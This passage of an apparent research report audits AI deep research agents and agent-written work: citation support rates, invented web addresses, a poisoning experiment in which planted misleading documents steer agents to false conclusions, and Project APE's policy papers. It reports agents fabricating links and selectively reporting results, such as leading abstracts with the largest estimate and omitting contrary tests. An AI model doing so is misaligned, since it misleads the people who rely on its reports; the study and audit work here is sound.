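Support rates differ just as much outside medicine. Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) had four commercial agents write investment reports on large American companies for *Deep FinResearch Bench*. The cited pages supported 86% of claims from OpenAI's agent, 76% from Perplexity's, 70% from Gemini's and 53% from Grok's. For all four, the cited pages supported claims with numbers less often than descriptive claims (74% versus 89% for Perplexity's). This gap matters for budget analyses and composite indices, which consist mostly of numbers.

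### Dead and invented web addresses

A broken link may lead to a page that has disappeared or to one that never existed. Rao and colleagues separated the two with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They requested each address and, if it failed, looked for an archived copy. They classed the failed address as stale if they found a copy and as invented if they didn't.

They applied this test to the answers that ten systems from 2025 gave to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. The abstract mentions 53,090 addresses, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of addresses were dead, and between 3% and 13% appeared to be invented. Google's deep research agent did worst, giving 113 addresses per question, of which 18.5% were dead and 13.3% apparently invented. OpenAI's gave 41 per question, with 10.1% dead and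 3.5% apparently invented, so most of its dead addresses had apparently once worked.

In a larger test, three models with web search answered expert questions in 32 fields and cited 168,021 URLs. The share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share reached 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, a field that many policy reports draw on.

Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invention as lower bounds, partly because they left out sites that block automated visitors. But a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented, which raises the rate. For a report like ENISA's, the test could show that some dead links once led to real pages, but it could not prove that the remaining addresses were made up.

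Invented addresses are fairly easy to remove. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that runs the same test and let them use it to correct their citations on 435 questions. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged. The program could not classify 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls and blocks.

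The experiment did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims. An agent that replaces a dead link with a live one may just be finding a source for a sentence already written, as Deloitte seems to have done in Australia.

### Where the errors enter

Onweller and colleagues at PwC tested whether agents cite better when they can search more. They varied the limit on tool calls, such as searches and page visits, from 2 to 150 for two models. As the limit rose, the share of claims that the cited page supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. At every limit, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were on topic.

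They suspect that the models mix up facts when combining too many pages. Their counting rule may add to the effect, because it treats a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it. A long passage that draws on several pages therefore has more chances to fail. In either case, a high number of searches doesn't show that the work was careful.

Models may also choose citations separately from content. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that its decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage, so the model can produce a well-formed citation to a passage it didn't use.

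Many deep research systems divide the work among several components. A planner drafts the outline, searchers summarise pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Hirsch and colleagues traced faults backwards through three such systems on 20 tasks, sampling about 200 sentences from most components.

For each faulty sentence in a final report, an LLM judge picks out the passages that support it from the text the writing component received. If the passages don't fully support the sentence, the component added something false. If only uncited passages support it, the component relied on material without a source. If cited passages support it but the sentence lacks some or all of their citations, the component lost them. If the judge finds none of these faults, it repeats the test on the component that supplied the passages, and continues until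 it finds a fault or reaches the original web page.

This method attributed 85% of AI-Q's faults to the orchestrator, 14.8% to the researchers, 0.4% to the searchers and none to the planner. It attributed MS-Agent's faults almost evenly to the orchestrator and a component that writes individual chapters, and all of TrajectoryKit's faults to the orchestrator.

These shares probably overstate the orchestrator's part. The search works backward from the end and stops at the first fault it finds, so if a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops a citation, only the orchestrator's fault is counted. AI-Q's researchers introduced faults in 70.8% of their sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator. Many of the researchers' faulty notes may never reach the report, but an auditor who can see the notes should check them too.

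Hirsch and colleagues also tried two repairs on AI-Q, using 50 questions. In one, they told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. In the other, they gave it extracts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes. Each repair raised the share of claims that the cited sources support from 64.5% to about 70%. The standard errors were three to four points, so the gain could partly be chance.

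### When one misleading document decides the conclusion

All these checks assume that the source is accurate. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested what happens when a source looks credible but is false. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and added documents that argued for it to the search results. The test system was closed, so these documents never reached the public web. The researchers ran two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models, and counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

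No report reached the false conclusion without the added documents. With one added document, an average of 54.7% of reports did. With two to five, the averages were only slightly higher, between 58% and 61%. This is an extreme case of misweighted evidence, because one document outweighed everything else the agent had found.

Agents adopted the false conclusion in 61% of reports when the document looked like a research paper and in 37.5% when it looked like a social media post. The document's position in the search results made little difference. Timing had the largest effect, with the rate rising from about 40% when the document arrived before the research began to 85.5% when it arrived just before the final writing, when the agent had little chance to find anything that contradicted it.

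Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models, including the three that ran the agents, had each judged misleading when asked to check them. Those three models still accepted them when the documents appeared in the middle of a long task.

Google's commercial agent was also vulnerable, although Zhu and colleagues had to supply the documents as files instead of search results. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. When the three documents came from institutions of low standing, the rate fell to 8%.

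Without added defences, DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on the model. Instructing it to verify evidence cut this to between 37% and 57%. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim cut it to between 20% and 58%, but that agent searched the same collection and could find the same false document again. A checker needs access to other evidence, or it may confirm the mistake.

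The experiment shows what agents do once they have found such a document, not how often they find one on the open web. A citation to the document passes both tests in this section, because the source exists and supports the claim, and DeepTRACE would count it as accurate. To notice the problem, a reviewer has to check whether any independent source agrees, which is easier if the agent keeps a provenance record.

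### How well the automatic graders agree with people

Nearly all the support rates above come from LLM judges, and the papers compare most of these judges with human graders on small samples. Several report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Study | What the judge decided | Human comparison | Agreement |
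|---|---|---|---|
| Venkit and colleagues | Whether a source supports a statement | 100 decisions | Correlation of 0.62 |
| Jeong | Whether a paper supports a claim | Spot check by non-experts | Kappa of 0.29 and 0.51 |
| Hirsch and colleagues | What kind of fault a sentence has, if any | 50 sentences | 76%; kappa of 0.62 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Whether a report endorses a false conclusion | 300 reports | 99.7%; kappa of 0.993 |

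Judges do very well when the question is narrow, such as whether a report endorses one known conclusion. Whether a source supports a claim is harder to judge, because the source may back only half the sentence or a weaker version of it. If the judge and the people in Venkit's study had each found support in half the cases, their correlation of 0.62 would mean they disagreed on about one case in five. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Venkit and colleagues say they do not treat the judge's output as ground truth.

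The choice of judge changes the result. When Jeong had Claude Opus 4.7 repeat the support audit, the share of real citations found not to support their claims fell from 15.9% to 10.6%. Both judges ranked the three models in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates. Haque and colleagues found that GPT-5 agreed with experts on the overall quality of investment reports 80% of the time, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.

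A judge may also score text from its own model family higher. In DeepTRACE the judge was GPT-5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 agent scored best, though that may be a coincidence. In Jeong's audit, the main judge, GLM-5.1, rated its own citations worst, which is somewhat reassuring. An auditor can reduce the risk by using a judge from a different company than the agent's.

Human labels also contain errors. Jeong's non-experts flagged fewer citations than the judge, and without specialists nobody can tell whether the judge was too strict or the non-experts missed real faults. In *DeepFact* (2026), a study of how to check claims in deep research reports, experts were more reliable when they audited existing verdicts than when they labelled claims once from scratch. Their accuracy reached 90.9% after repeated rounds of auditing, compared with 83.4% for the study's automatic checker. A reviewer can likewise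 treat an LLM judge's verdicts as a list of passages to reread, and ask for the judge's reasons before accepting a verdict.

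## The Global Data Barometer: testing agents as researchers for a country index

The Global Data Barometer is a composite index of how well countries govern, share and use data for the public good. It depends on thousands of judgements about whether a document supports an answer, and it publishes those judgements with their sources. Human experts produced its scores. In June and July 2025, the Barometer's team tested whether AI systems could do the same work, so the two sets of answers can be compared question by question.

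### From an expert's answer to a country's score

*First Edition Report* (Davies and Fumega, 2022) sets out the scoring rules. The Barometer's first edition covered 109 countries. For each country, researchers answered questions on 39 indicators and gave a written justification and sources for each indicator. The team then added 14 indicators from outside sources.

Most indicators have three kinds of question. Existence questions ask whether a law or dataset exists and what status it has. Element questions ask what it contains, and "partially" earns half the points of "yes". Extent questions ask how much of the country it covers. Element points add up to at most 100, and the answers on existence and extent multiply that total by a number between 0 and 1.

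Davies and Fumega work through the indicator on data protection for an imaginary country:

| What the law contains | Points available | Answer | Points scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice or consent | 16 | Yes | 16 |
| Access to one's data and correction | 16 | Yes | 16 |
| Duties of data holders | 16 | Yes | 16 |
| Redress | 16 | Partially | 8 |
| Notification of breaches | 16 | Partially | 8 |
| Protection of location data | 10 | Partially | 5 |
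| Algorithmic decisions | 10 | No | 0 |
| Exceptions made for COVID-19 | −20 | Partially | −10 |
| Total | | | 59 |

The total of 59 is multiplied by 0.9 because the country's rules lack the full force of law, and by 0.85 because they don't apply to every sector, which gives the indicator a score of 45.135. The indicator makes up 10% of the governance pillar, which makes up 30% of the overall score, so its overall weight is 3%. The other pillars are capability (24%), availability of data (42%), and use and impact (4%).

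Under these rules, some wrong answers lower a country's score far more than others, though a plain error rate counts each as one mistake. If the researcher overlooked a clause on algorithmic decisions, the country would lose 10 × 0.9 × 0.85 = 7.65 points on the indicator and about 0.2 points overall. If the researcher missed the whole framework, the existence multiplier would be 0 and the country would lose all 45 points on the indicator, or about 1.4 overall.

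The published rules are also inconsistent in two places. For a dataset that is online but not because of government action, the main text gives a multiplier of 0.9 and the appendix gives 0.5, so a dataset with every desired feature would score either 90 or 50. The worked example assigns 0.85 to an extent answer between the middle and top levels, but the appendix's general rule assigns such answers 0.9, which would raise the example's score to 47.79. These inconsistencies may not have affected the real scores, but a reviewer would have to recalculate some of those scores from the open data to find out.

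Under the Global Data Barometer's *2nd Edition Survey Manual*, a coordinator reviews each answer first, then a headquarters reviewer, then the central team together with partner organisations that know the theme. The first edition had similar rounds of review, yet Davies and Fumega were certain that some of its 107,389 data points were still open to question, because researchers had missed sources or read them too generously. They also gave one indicator, on the languages in which governments publish data, a weight of zero after checks showed that its answers weren't robust.

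### The pilot, phase by phase

The Global Data Barometer's *2nd Edition Report* (May 2025) covered 43 countries. The pilot used that edition's expert answers as the benchmark.

In the first phase, the team gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap Google model, the text of data protection laws from 34 countries and asked it the Barometer's element questions. The model's training data ended in January 2025, so it could not have included the new answers, though it may have included those from the first edition. On average, the model's answers matched the experts' about 62% of the time.

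The 62% match is hard to interpret without knowing how often each answer occurred. If every question had three equally common answers, random guessing would match the experts a third of the time, and 62% would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.43. But if most of the laws contained most of the provisions, a program that always answered "yes" might have done as well as the model.

Agreement was high on basic provisions, such as the right to move one's data to another provider, where a single clause settles the answer. It was lower on newer issues, such as group privacy and automated decisions, where a reader may have to infer the answer from general clauses or find it in another law. Some of those mismatches may come from the test's set-up, because an expert could consult other laws but the model had only the text it received.

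In several mismatches, the model had found a relevant provision in a long document that the expert had partly overlooked. In others, the model had misread the law. The match rate therefore measures agreement rather than accuracy. To learn how accurate either side is, a reviewer needs a third person to read the law behind each mismatch. This check would still miss any clause that both the expert and the model overlooked, because their answers would match.

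The second phase tested whether agents could find the evidence themselves. The team asked deep research agents from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity to find Brazil's data protection framework, and all three found it and gave working links. They also found related texts, including a bill on AI from OpenAI's agent and the Consumer Protection Code from Perplexity's. Both were relevant, but a coder who counted the bill as law would score Brazil too high.

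Rules on data sharing were harder to find because they are scattered across many documents. Google's agent concentrated on personal data law and treated open data policy as a side issue. OpenAI's agent covered more areas, including sharing inside government, but in less depth. No agent found every type of rule. Using one agent for some countries and another for the rest could therefore create differences in the index that come only from the tools. The team suggested pooling the results of several agents. This would reduce omissions, but someone would still have to remove the irrelevant material.

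In the third phase, the agents found the evidence and answered the questions themselves for four indicators, again for Brazil. The average mismatch with the experts was 42%. Their answers differed on 2 of 12 questions about data protection and 17 of 25 about land tenure, where the data are spread over several systems. (The published percentages, 19% and 69%, differ slightly from these counts.) The data protection result looks better than the first phase's, even though the agents had to find the law themselves, but it comes from a different tool and a single country. With only 12 questions, the true mismatch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 48%.

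One error concerned bulk access, the ability to download a whole dataset at once. An agent found an "API Access" button on a government data site and took the label as proof of bulk access. The agent could not press the button, so it did not know whether the API (an interface through which programs request data) worked. Even a working API may release only a few records at a time. A reviewer who only opened the link would see the same button and might well approve the answer, so reviewers have to try to download the data.

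### Newer tests of models as index coders

The pilot's tools are now well over a year old, and the team used simple prompts without trying to improve them. Newer agents that can operate a browser may avoid that mistake, because they could press the button. The tests published since then use different tasks, so they don't measure how much the 42% has fallen.

Models can agree with experts much more often than they did in the pilot when they are given the text and a clear set of rules. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), the best models agreed with a reference coding of interview transcripts 87% to 93% of the time. Two experienced coders had prepared that reference with a well-specified codebook and plenty of time. The Barometer's questions probably require more legal interpretation, and its benchmark came from routine fieldwork, so these differences,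 rather than the models, may explain part of the gap.

Finding text for every country is harder. *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (2026) used language models to fill in a survey about science, technology and innovation policies in six countries. Enough suitable web text was available for 68% of Germany's policies but only 41% of Türkiye's. If an index maker treated missing text as a "no", Türkiye would lose points for lacking suitable web text, regardless of its policies.

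Afonso and colleagues tried to prevent that by making their agent record a gap when it could not find an answer. When the agent, running on GPT-5.5, updated the tax expenditure database, it filled all 181 cells about laws, institutions and reporting, but only 16 of 48 cells for revenue forgone as a share of GDP. Most of the gaps came from a rule that all of a country's figures should, with few exceptions, come from the same report and the same year. The agent could have filled more cells by mixing reports, but the numbers would have been harder to compare.

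An auditor should look harder at the 181 complete cells than at the 32 gaps. The agent explained the gaps, but it found answers to all the remaining questions in all eight countries, which is a little surprising. The run also produced only 136 evidence records for 197 filled cells, so some records must support several cells or some cells must have no record of their own. Afonso and colleagues designed a check in which a second agent would reread the sources, but they did not run it, so their test measures how much of a dataset an agent can fill but not how accurately.

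A model may also answer from memory. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested whether models can reproduce the scores of V-Dem, a project in which several experts rate each aspect of a country's democracy. The test covered 53 indicators in 171 countries. The models received only a country's name, the year 2023 and a V-Dem question with its scale, with no documents. Every model did worse on scores that had changed since the previous year. V-Dem had published its scores before developers trained the models, so the models may have recalled some of the scores they matched.

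People consult an index largely to see what has changed. A model that repeats last year's scores will be right about most countries but will miss changes in those that have just had a coup or passed a reform. A high overall match rate can hide these errors, so an index maker should report the error rate for changed scores separately.

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Afonso and colleagues' run would have cost about $21 at list prices. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used four models to score twelve countries over time, in roughly 1,600 calls that cost about $15. The paper recommends using models for a first pass and having an expert look at cases where they disagree. That is a sensible way to direct experts' time, but agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people. Human coders make different mistakes, which partly cancel out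 across a team. Afonso and colleagues warn that one model's bias affects every country it codes, and models trained on similar text may share the same bias.

### How aggregation, weights and wrong values move ranks

Index makers combine their components in different ways. Puerta Pereira compared nine AI indexes in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* and found that seven calculate an overall score, most by adding or averaging their components. An arithmetic mean lets a country make up for a weakness with strengths elsewhere, while a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n values) penalises uneven performance.

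Suppose country A scores 70 on all five components of an index, while country B scores 90 on four and 20 on the fifth. The last two columns of the table show what happens if a coder gets one of B's values wrong.

| | A | B | B, with 20 miscoded as 30 | B, with one 90 miscoded as 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 76 | 78 | 68 |
| Geometric mean | 70 | 67 | 72 | 59 |

With the correct values, B leads on the arithmetic mean and A leads on the geometric mean. The small error in B's weak component puts B ahead on the geometric mean without changing the order on the arithmetic mean. The larger error in a strong component puts A ahead on the arithmetic mean, and A keeps its lead on the geometric mean.

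The geometric mean is very sensitive to errors in low values. B overtakes A on this measure once a coder enters about 26 instead of 20. On the arithmetic mean, A would catch up only if errors in B's values added up to more than 30 points. If an agent missed the evidence for B's fifth component and entered 0, B's geometric mean would be 0, whatever its other scores. The Barometer's existence multiplier has this effect within a single indicator, but the Barometer then adds the indicators together.

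Weights can also reverse the order. If the fifth component has weight w and the other four share the rest, B's arithmetic score is 90(1 − w) + 20w, or 90 − 70w. B leads A if this is above 70, which requires w to be below 2/7, or about 29%. B is therefore ahead with equal weights of 20%, but an index maker who thinks the fifth component deserves a third of the weight would put A first on the same evidence.

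A pilot index called CORDA shows how large the effect can be with real countries. It scores 27 countries on how well placed they are to withstand AI's effects on democracy, using 117 indicators grouped into five drivers such as economic inequality and polarisation. Its makers don't report using agents to compile it. New Zealand ranks 10th on the arithmetic mean of the drivers but falls to 19th on the geometric mean, because its score for polarisation is relatively weak. The ranking almost always held when the makers changed the weights, the way they rescaled indicators or the way they filled in missing data. Only the choice between the two means had a large effect. That choice depends on whether strong institutions can compensate for a divided public, which fact-checking can't settle.

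CORDA also rescales each indicator so that the lowest country gets the minimum score and the highest gets the maximum. One wrong value can therefore change every country's score. If raw values run from 10 to 50, a country at 30 scores 50 out of 100. If a coder mistakenly enters 90 for the top country, the country at 30 drops to 25 even though its own value is correct. The Barometer avoids this by scoring countries against a fixed standard. In its first edition, the average country scored about 34 out of 100, and none scored above 70.

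### An audit routine for indices

An audit can begin with double-coding, in which a second person answers a sample of the questions without seeing the first answers. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), a study of AI rules at 20 Australian universities, used this method. A researcher coded 300 rows with help from Claude Code and personally reviewed 201 that a set of rules had flagged as doubtful. A second coder, who used no AI, independently coded 75 rows. The two coders disagreed 32 times, which is 43% of the sample if no row had more than one disagreement.

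The researcher recorded the outcome of each disagreement but left the dataset unchanged. This prevents anyone from improving the score afterwards, but it also leaves any errors in place. If the same rate of disagreement held for the 225 rows that the second coder never saw, about 96 of them would be open to dispute. An index maker who found this much disagreement should rewrite the coding rules and recode the data before publishing a ranking.

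If coders disagree on about 20% of answers, a sample of roughly 250 double-coded answers is enough to estimate the disagreement rate to within five percentage points. The sample should include answers from every indicator, because the pilot's results for data protection and land tenure were so far apart that their average describes neither. In an index like the Barometer, every answer that something does not exist is worth checking, since each one sets a whole indicator to zero.

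Index makers should also publish the evidence for each cell, not just a link. Afonso and colleagues required a quotation, its exact place in the source, and a working address or page number. In one record, on Argentina's revenue losses from value-added tax, the source had no total in pesos, so the agent added two rows of the table, 10,632,064.4 million and 1,311,227.6 million, and noted that it had done so. A reviewer can check the sum in a minute and decide whether the two rows belong together. For a "no" answer, the record should list the searches that found nothing. For a question about access to data, it should give the date and result of an attempted download.

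Published evidence also protects other indices, since index makers often reuse each other's data. The Barometer takes its 14 secondary indicators from outside sources. The Blavatnik Index of Public Administration uses a World Bank survey of government technology, but its makers calculate their own totals from the raw answers, partly because the survey's overall results are hard to trace to anything a government could change. Anyone who reuses only an index's final score inherits its coding errors and its weights, and can't separate the two.

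The reviewer can then vary the weights and the method of aggregation with a few lines of code, once the data are public. A basic set of tests would use equal weights, the published weights, the geometric mean, and versions that leave out one component at a time. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool lets readers adjust the weights. The tests should include only choices that someone could defend, because absurd weights can overturn almost any ranking.

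Finally, the index should report each country's range of ranks. New Zealand's entry in CORDA would be "10th to 19th" if those were its extremes, which is much more informative for a minister than "10th". To account for coding errors, a reviewer can change answers at random at the error rate found by double-coding, recalculate the ranking a thousand times, and report the range that contains 90% of each country's results. Random changes will understate the uncertainty if an agent makes the same mistake for a whole group of countries, for example by missing sources in Portuguese. In that case, the reviewer should change the answers for that group together and check whether its countries move past others close to them in the ranking.

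## Project APE: a thousand policy evaluations written by agents

In the Barometer's pilot, agents looked for answers to questions that people had written. In Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), agents do nearly everything, from choosing a policy to writing a paper about its effects. David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab launched the project in early 2026, on the grounds that most of the world's policies are never rigorously evaluated. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, counted 1,000 APE papers by 13 April.

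### From a policy to a published paper

A person starts each run by choosing settings. Big Muddy's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026), a blog post about the launch, lists seven, including the policy area, the statistical method and how risky the ideas can be. Claude Code then proposes research questions, and other models rank them. According to a summary of Social Catalyst Lab's methodology page, *Project APE*, the pipeline ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and eleven models from seven providers ranked ideas, reviewed drafts and audited code.

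The agent downloads public data, for example from the US Census Bureau. If it can't get the data it needs, it is instructed to switch to another question rather than invent data. It saves a time-stamped research plan, writes and runs the statistical code, and drafts the paper. Models then advise the agent, check any theory, look at the tables and figures, comment on the prose and write journal-style referee reports. The agent revises the paper in response. Automated checks scan the code for invented data and rerun it to see whether the output matches the paper. The lab publishes the papers, code and data, along with earlier versions and failures.

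Most of the papers rely mainly on difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a place that adopted a policy with the change in a place that didn't. Suppose a state raises its tobacco tax and the share of adults who smoke falls from 20% to 16%, while in a neighbouring state with no tax rise it falls from 21% to 19%. The estimated effect of the tax rise is (16 − 20) − (19 − 21) = −2 percentage points. In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) had a model classify 912 of the papers and found that 74% relied mainly on this method, compared with 24% of 41 papers from two leading economics journals.

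That estimate is right only if smoking would have fallen equally in both states without the tax. If the first state also banned smoking in bars that year, the estimate wrongly attributes the ban's effect to the tax, and rerunning the code will still return −2. Li suspects that agents favour the method because it is common in their training data and easy to write up. But users could also pick the method in the settings, so their choices may explain some of the concentration.

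### How the tournament ranks papers

The lab compares the agents' papers with each other and with published ones in a tournament. The judge is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, which the lab chose partly because a Claude judge might favour text written by Claude. It reads two papers without being told which is AI-written, picks the better one, and repeats the comparison with the order reversed. The lab instructs it to favour novel questions that challenge conventional wisdom, credible evidence of cause and effect, and openness about limitations, although a minister might care more about a correct answer than a novel question.

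The results feed into TrueSkill, a rating system Microsoft Research developed to match players on Xbox Live. Each paper has an estimated quality, μ, and an uncertainty, σ, which shrinks with more matches. The tournament ranks papers by μ − 3σ, a deliberately low estimate of quality. The table uses TrueSkill's standard settings, in which every paper starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, and leaves out draws. The last row is a made-up paper with many matches.

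| Paper | μ | σ | μ − 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matches yet | 25.0 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Won its only match, against another new paper | 29.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Lost its only match, against another new paper | 20.8 | 7.2 | −0.8 |
| Many matches, average results | 25.0 | 1.5 | 20.5 |

The paper that won its only match has the highest estimated quality but ranks far below the average paper with a long record. This ranking method is good for choosing the best papers, since one lucky win can't put a paper at the top, but it is bad for finding the worst, because many papers near the bottom may have been in very few matches.

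A paper that fails an integrity check receives "virtual losses", which count as defeats in matches it never played. A low rank can therefore result from a weak argument, code that doesn't run, or too few matches.

Human papers score well above AI papers on Elo, the chess rating system, which the tournament also reports. Zampa compared 41 human papers with 981 AI papers and found mean scores of 1743 and 1263. By the standard Elo formula, a paper 480 points ahead should win 1/(1 + 10^(−480/400)), or 94%, of its matches. Li reports that human papers actually won 82.9%, probably because ratings vary widely within both groups.

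At the launch in February, AI papers won only 3.5% of their matches against human ones. Li's figure implies a win rate of at most about 17%. Part of this apparent rapid progress may reflect a different judging standard, because the judge at launch was a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, according to Big Muddy.

### Why AI papers do better in crowded fields

Zampa tested whether agents do better on topics that economists have already studied heavily. A program turned the abstracts of the APE papers and of 1.67 million economics papers published since 2000 into lists of numbers, which are close together when the texts have similar meanings. An APE paper counted as well supported by the literature if its 100 nearest neighbours were close to it.

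Among AI papers, one standard deviation more support was associated with 45 more Elo points (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). A gain of that size would raise a paper's chance of beating an equally rated opponent from 50% to about 56%. Among human papers, the difference was 11 points (interval −34 to 56).

Agents may write better papers on familiar topics because they have more examples to imitate, or the judge, itself a language model, may rate familiar topics more highly. Zampa leans towards the first explanation, because a biased judge should have favoured familiar human papers too. This is weak evidence, because there are only 41 human papers and their interval includes 45, so the pattern could be just as strong among them as among the AI papers. Early drafts of the human papers may also have been in the judge's training data. Zampa suggests having people judge the papers, which would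 help separate the two explanations.

If the agents are responsible, the pattern matters for the project's purpose. Many unevaluated policies resemble well-studied ones, such as a minimum wage in a region nobody has examined, and an agent can borrow a tested approach for these. An unusual policy is harder for the agent to evaluate, and a reviewer would also have fewer earlier studies to compare with the result.

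### Ideas against execution

Li examined whether the AI papers lose because of their questions or how they answer them. To score the ideas, Li had a model reduce each abstract and introduction to a short paragraph. Two models trained on past publication decisions then estimated the probability that the idea was of top-journal quality, which averaged 47.1% for human papers and 16.5% for AI papers. To score execution, Li had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite read the full text, and it gave human papers 4.38 out of 5 and AI papers 3.84. The execution gap was widest for explaining why a policy had its effect and was not significant for robustness checks, which repeat an analysis with different reasonable choices.

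Li attributes 71% of the overall gap to ideas. The gap is 2.23 standard deviations in ideas and 0.90 in execution, and 71% is the first number divided by the sum of the two. That share depends on how different models spread their scores, so it doesn't mean that better questions would close 71% of the gap.

The Gemini model also assigns the execution score by reading the paper, without running its code. An agent that assigned a tax rise to the wrong year could therefore still score well if it described its method clearly. The score is a limited guide even to tournament rank, with a correlation of only 0.40, although the same model supplied both judgements.

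### Looking for p-hacking

P-hacking means trying several versions of an analysis and reporting the ones that reach statistical significance. By convention, a result is significant if one at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when the policy has no effect. Ten independent tests of a policy with no effect have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of producing at least one significant result. Versions of the same analysis usually overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. An agent can run hundreds of versions at almost no cost.

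Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) introduces a post by the economist Scott Cunningham, who used Claude Code to extract all 651 papers then in the collection and sent them to OpenAI's models for analysis. He mainly wanted to learn what agents believe people expect a persuasive policy evaluation to sound like. The agents that wrote the papers had worked without human guidance, unlike those in experiments that prompt agents towards a result.

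Economists usually look for p-hacking by counting results just above and just below the significance threshold. If researchers push results past the threshold, too many will fall just above it. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, discusses a paper that applied this and related tests to published economics. Its authors concluded that difference-in-differences studies showed more p-hacking or selective publication than randomised trials, but less than studies that used instrumental variables.

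In journals, an excess of results just above the significance threshold can also arise because editors reject papers that find no effect. Project APE publishes its failures, so an excess there would point more directly to the agents' own choices. But a smooth distribution wouldn't rule out selective reporting, because an agent that leads with the largest of several estimates may land far above the threshold, where this test wouldn't detect it.

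In another system, described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer re-ran the code behind five agent-written drafts and reproduced the reported numbers every time. But one draft's abstract opened with the largest of four estimates, and the draft omitted planned tests that had given different results.

In another of the five, the agent added numerical features called embeddings to its model. As a control, it tried scrambled embeddings, which changed the results just as much. This suggests the real ones contributed little. Before seeing the results, the agent had written a rule for when to qualify such a finding, but the abstract presented the gain without applying that rule. The reviewer could detect this only by comparing the abstract with the plan and the control results. The agents adopted 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings in full and the other 11 in part.

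### What outsiders can check, and who has checked it

An outsider could examine an APE paper in the same way, without the lab's permission. SourcePulse's *ape-papers* lists the papers, their source text, the code, the data and the time-stamped plans in the public archive. If the tobacco study were in the archive, a reviewer could read the tax law to confirm its date, download the smoking figures again from the statistics agency, try other comparison states and check whether the headline estimate was the planned one.

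The code that runs the agents and the tournament is not public. The archive copies a private repository when a paper comes out, so outsiders have to trust the dates on the plans. Git, the software that records these dates, lets users set them to whatever they choose. Claude Code keeps an execution log that includes abandoned work, as Cunningham explains in causalinf's *Claude Code 50*, but SourcePulse doesn't list these logs among the released files. Without them, a reviewer may not know how many estimates the agent tried before choosing one.

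The archive allows far more human checking than people have done. Yanagizawa-Drott planned in February to have people evaluate the papers once there were 1,000, but the assessments of the collection by Li, Zampa, Cunningham and the lab all relied on models to judge or read the papers. Li and Zampa acknowledge the lack of human judges as a limitation. *FARS* (2026), which describes another automated system, used human experts and also compared the system's papers with their underlying files, on the grounds that automated reviewers are poor at detecting invented citations and methods that differ from the code.

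Even a small collection can go unchecked. In *AI-Generated Economics Papers*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) released five papers produced by an automated system, each with a full replication package, and warned that nobody had verified them.

Open files make an audit easier, but it still takes days to audit a paper that few people will read. A random sample would be enough, though. Experts who checked 100 of the 1,000 papers could estimate the share with a serious error to within about seven percentage points, and would learn which kinds of error the automated checks miss.

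### Severe errors in 842 papers

The latest results come from a larger machine check, in which Yanagizawa-Drott and a colleague, Olaf Willner, ran an AI verifier on 1,000 APE papers. According to a report in The Economist quoted by Cowen (2026) in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, the verifier found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842. Some of these errors invalidated the paper's headline result. Many of these papers had presumably passed the earlier test that their code ran and its output matched the text.

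The exact count may be wrong, because a verifier can miss errors and report false ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. The 158 APE papers without a severe flag may therefore still have serious gaps.

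Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and even a low rate of them can greatly inflate a count of flagged papers. A verifier that wrongly called 2% of claims severe errors would have a 55% chance of flagging a flawless paper after examining 40 of its claims. Human experts could recheck a sample of the 842 to find out how much this matters.

For comparison, The Economist had Refine, a company that checks research, examine 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals in 2026. Refine flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but found a grave error in only 10% of the papers. The two checks used different procedures, and a person at Refine reviewed the serious errors, which should have removed some false alarms. The journal papers had also passed human refereeing. But the gap between 84% and 10% is probably too large to be explained by the difference in procedures alone.

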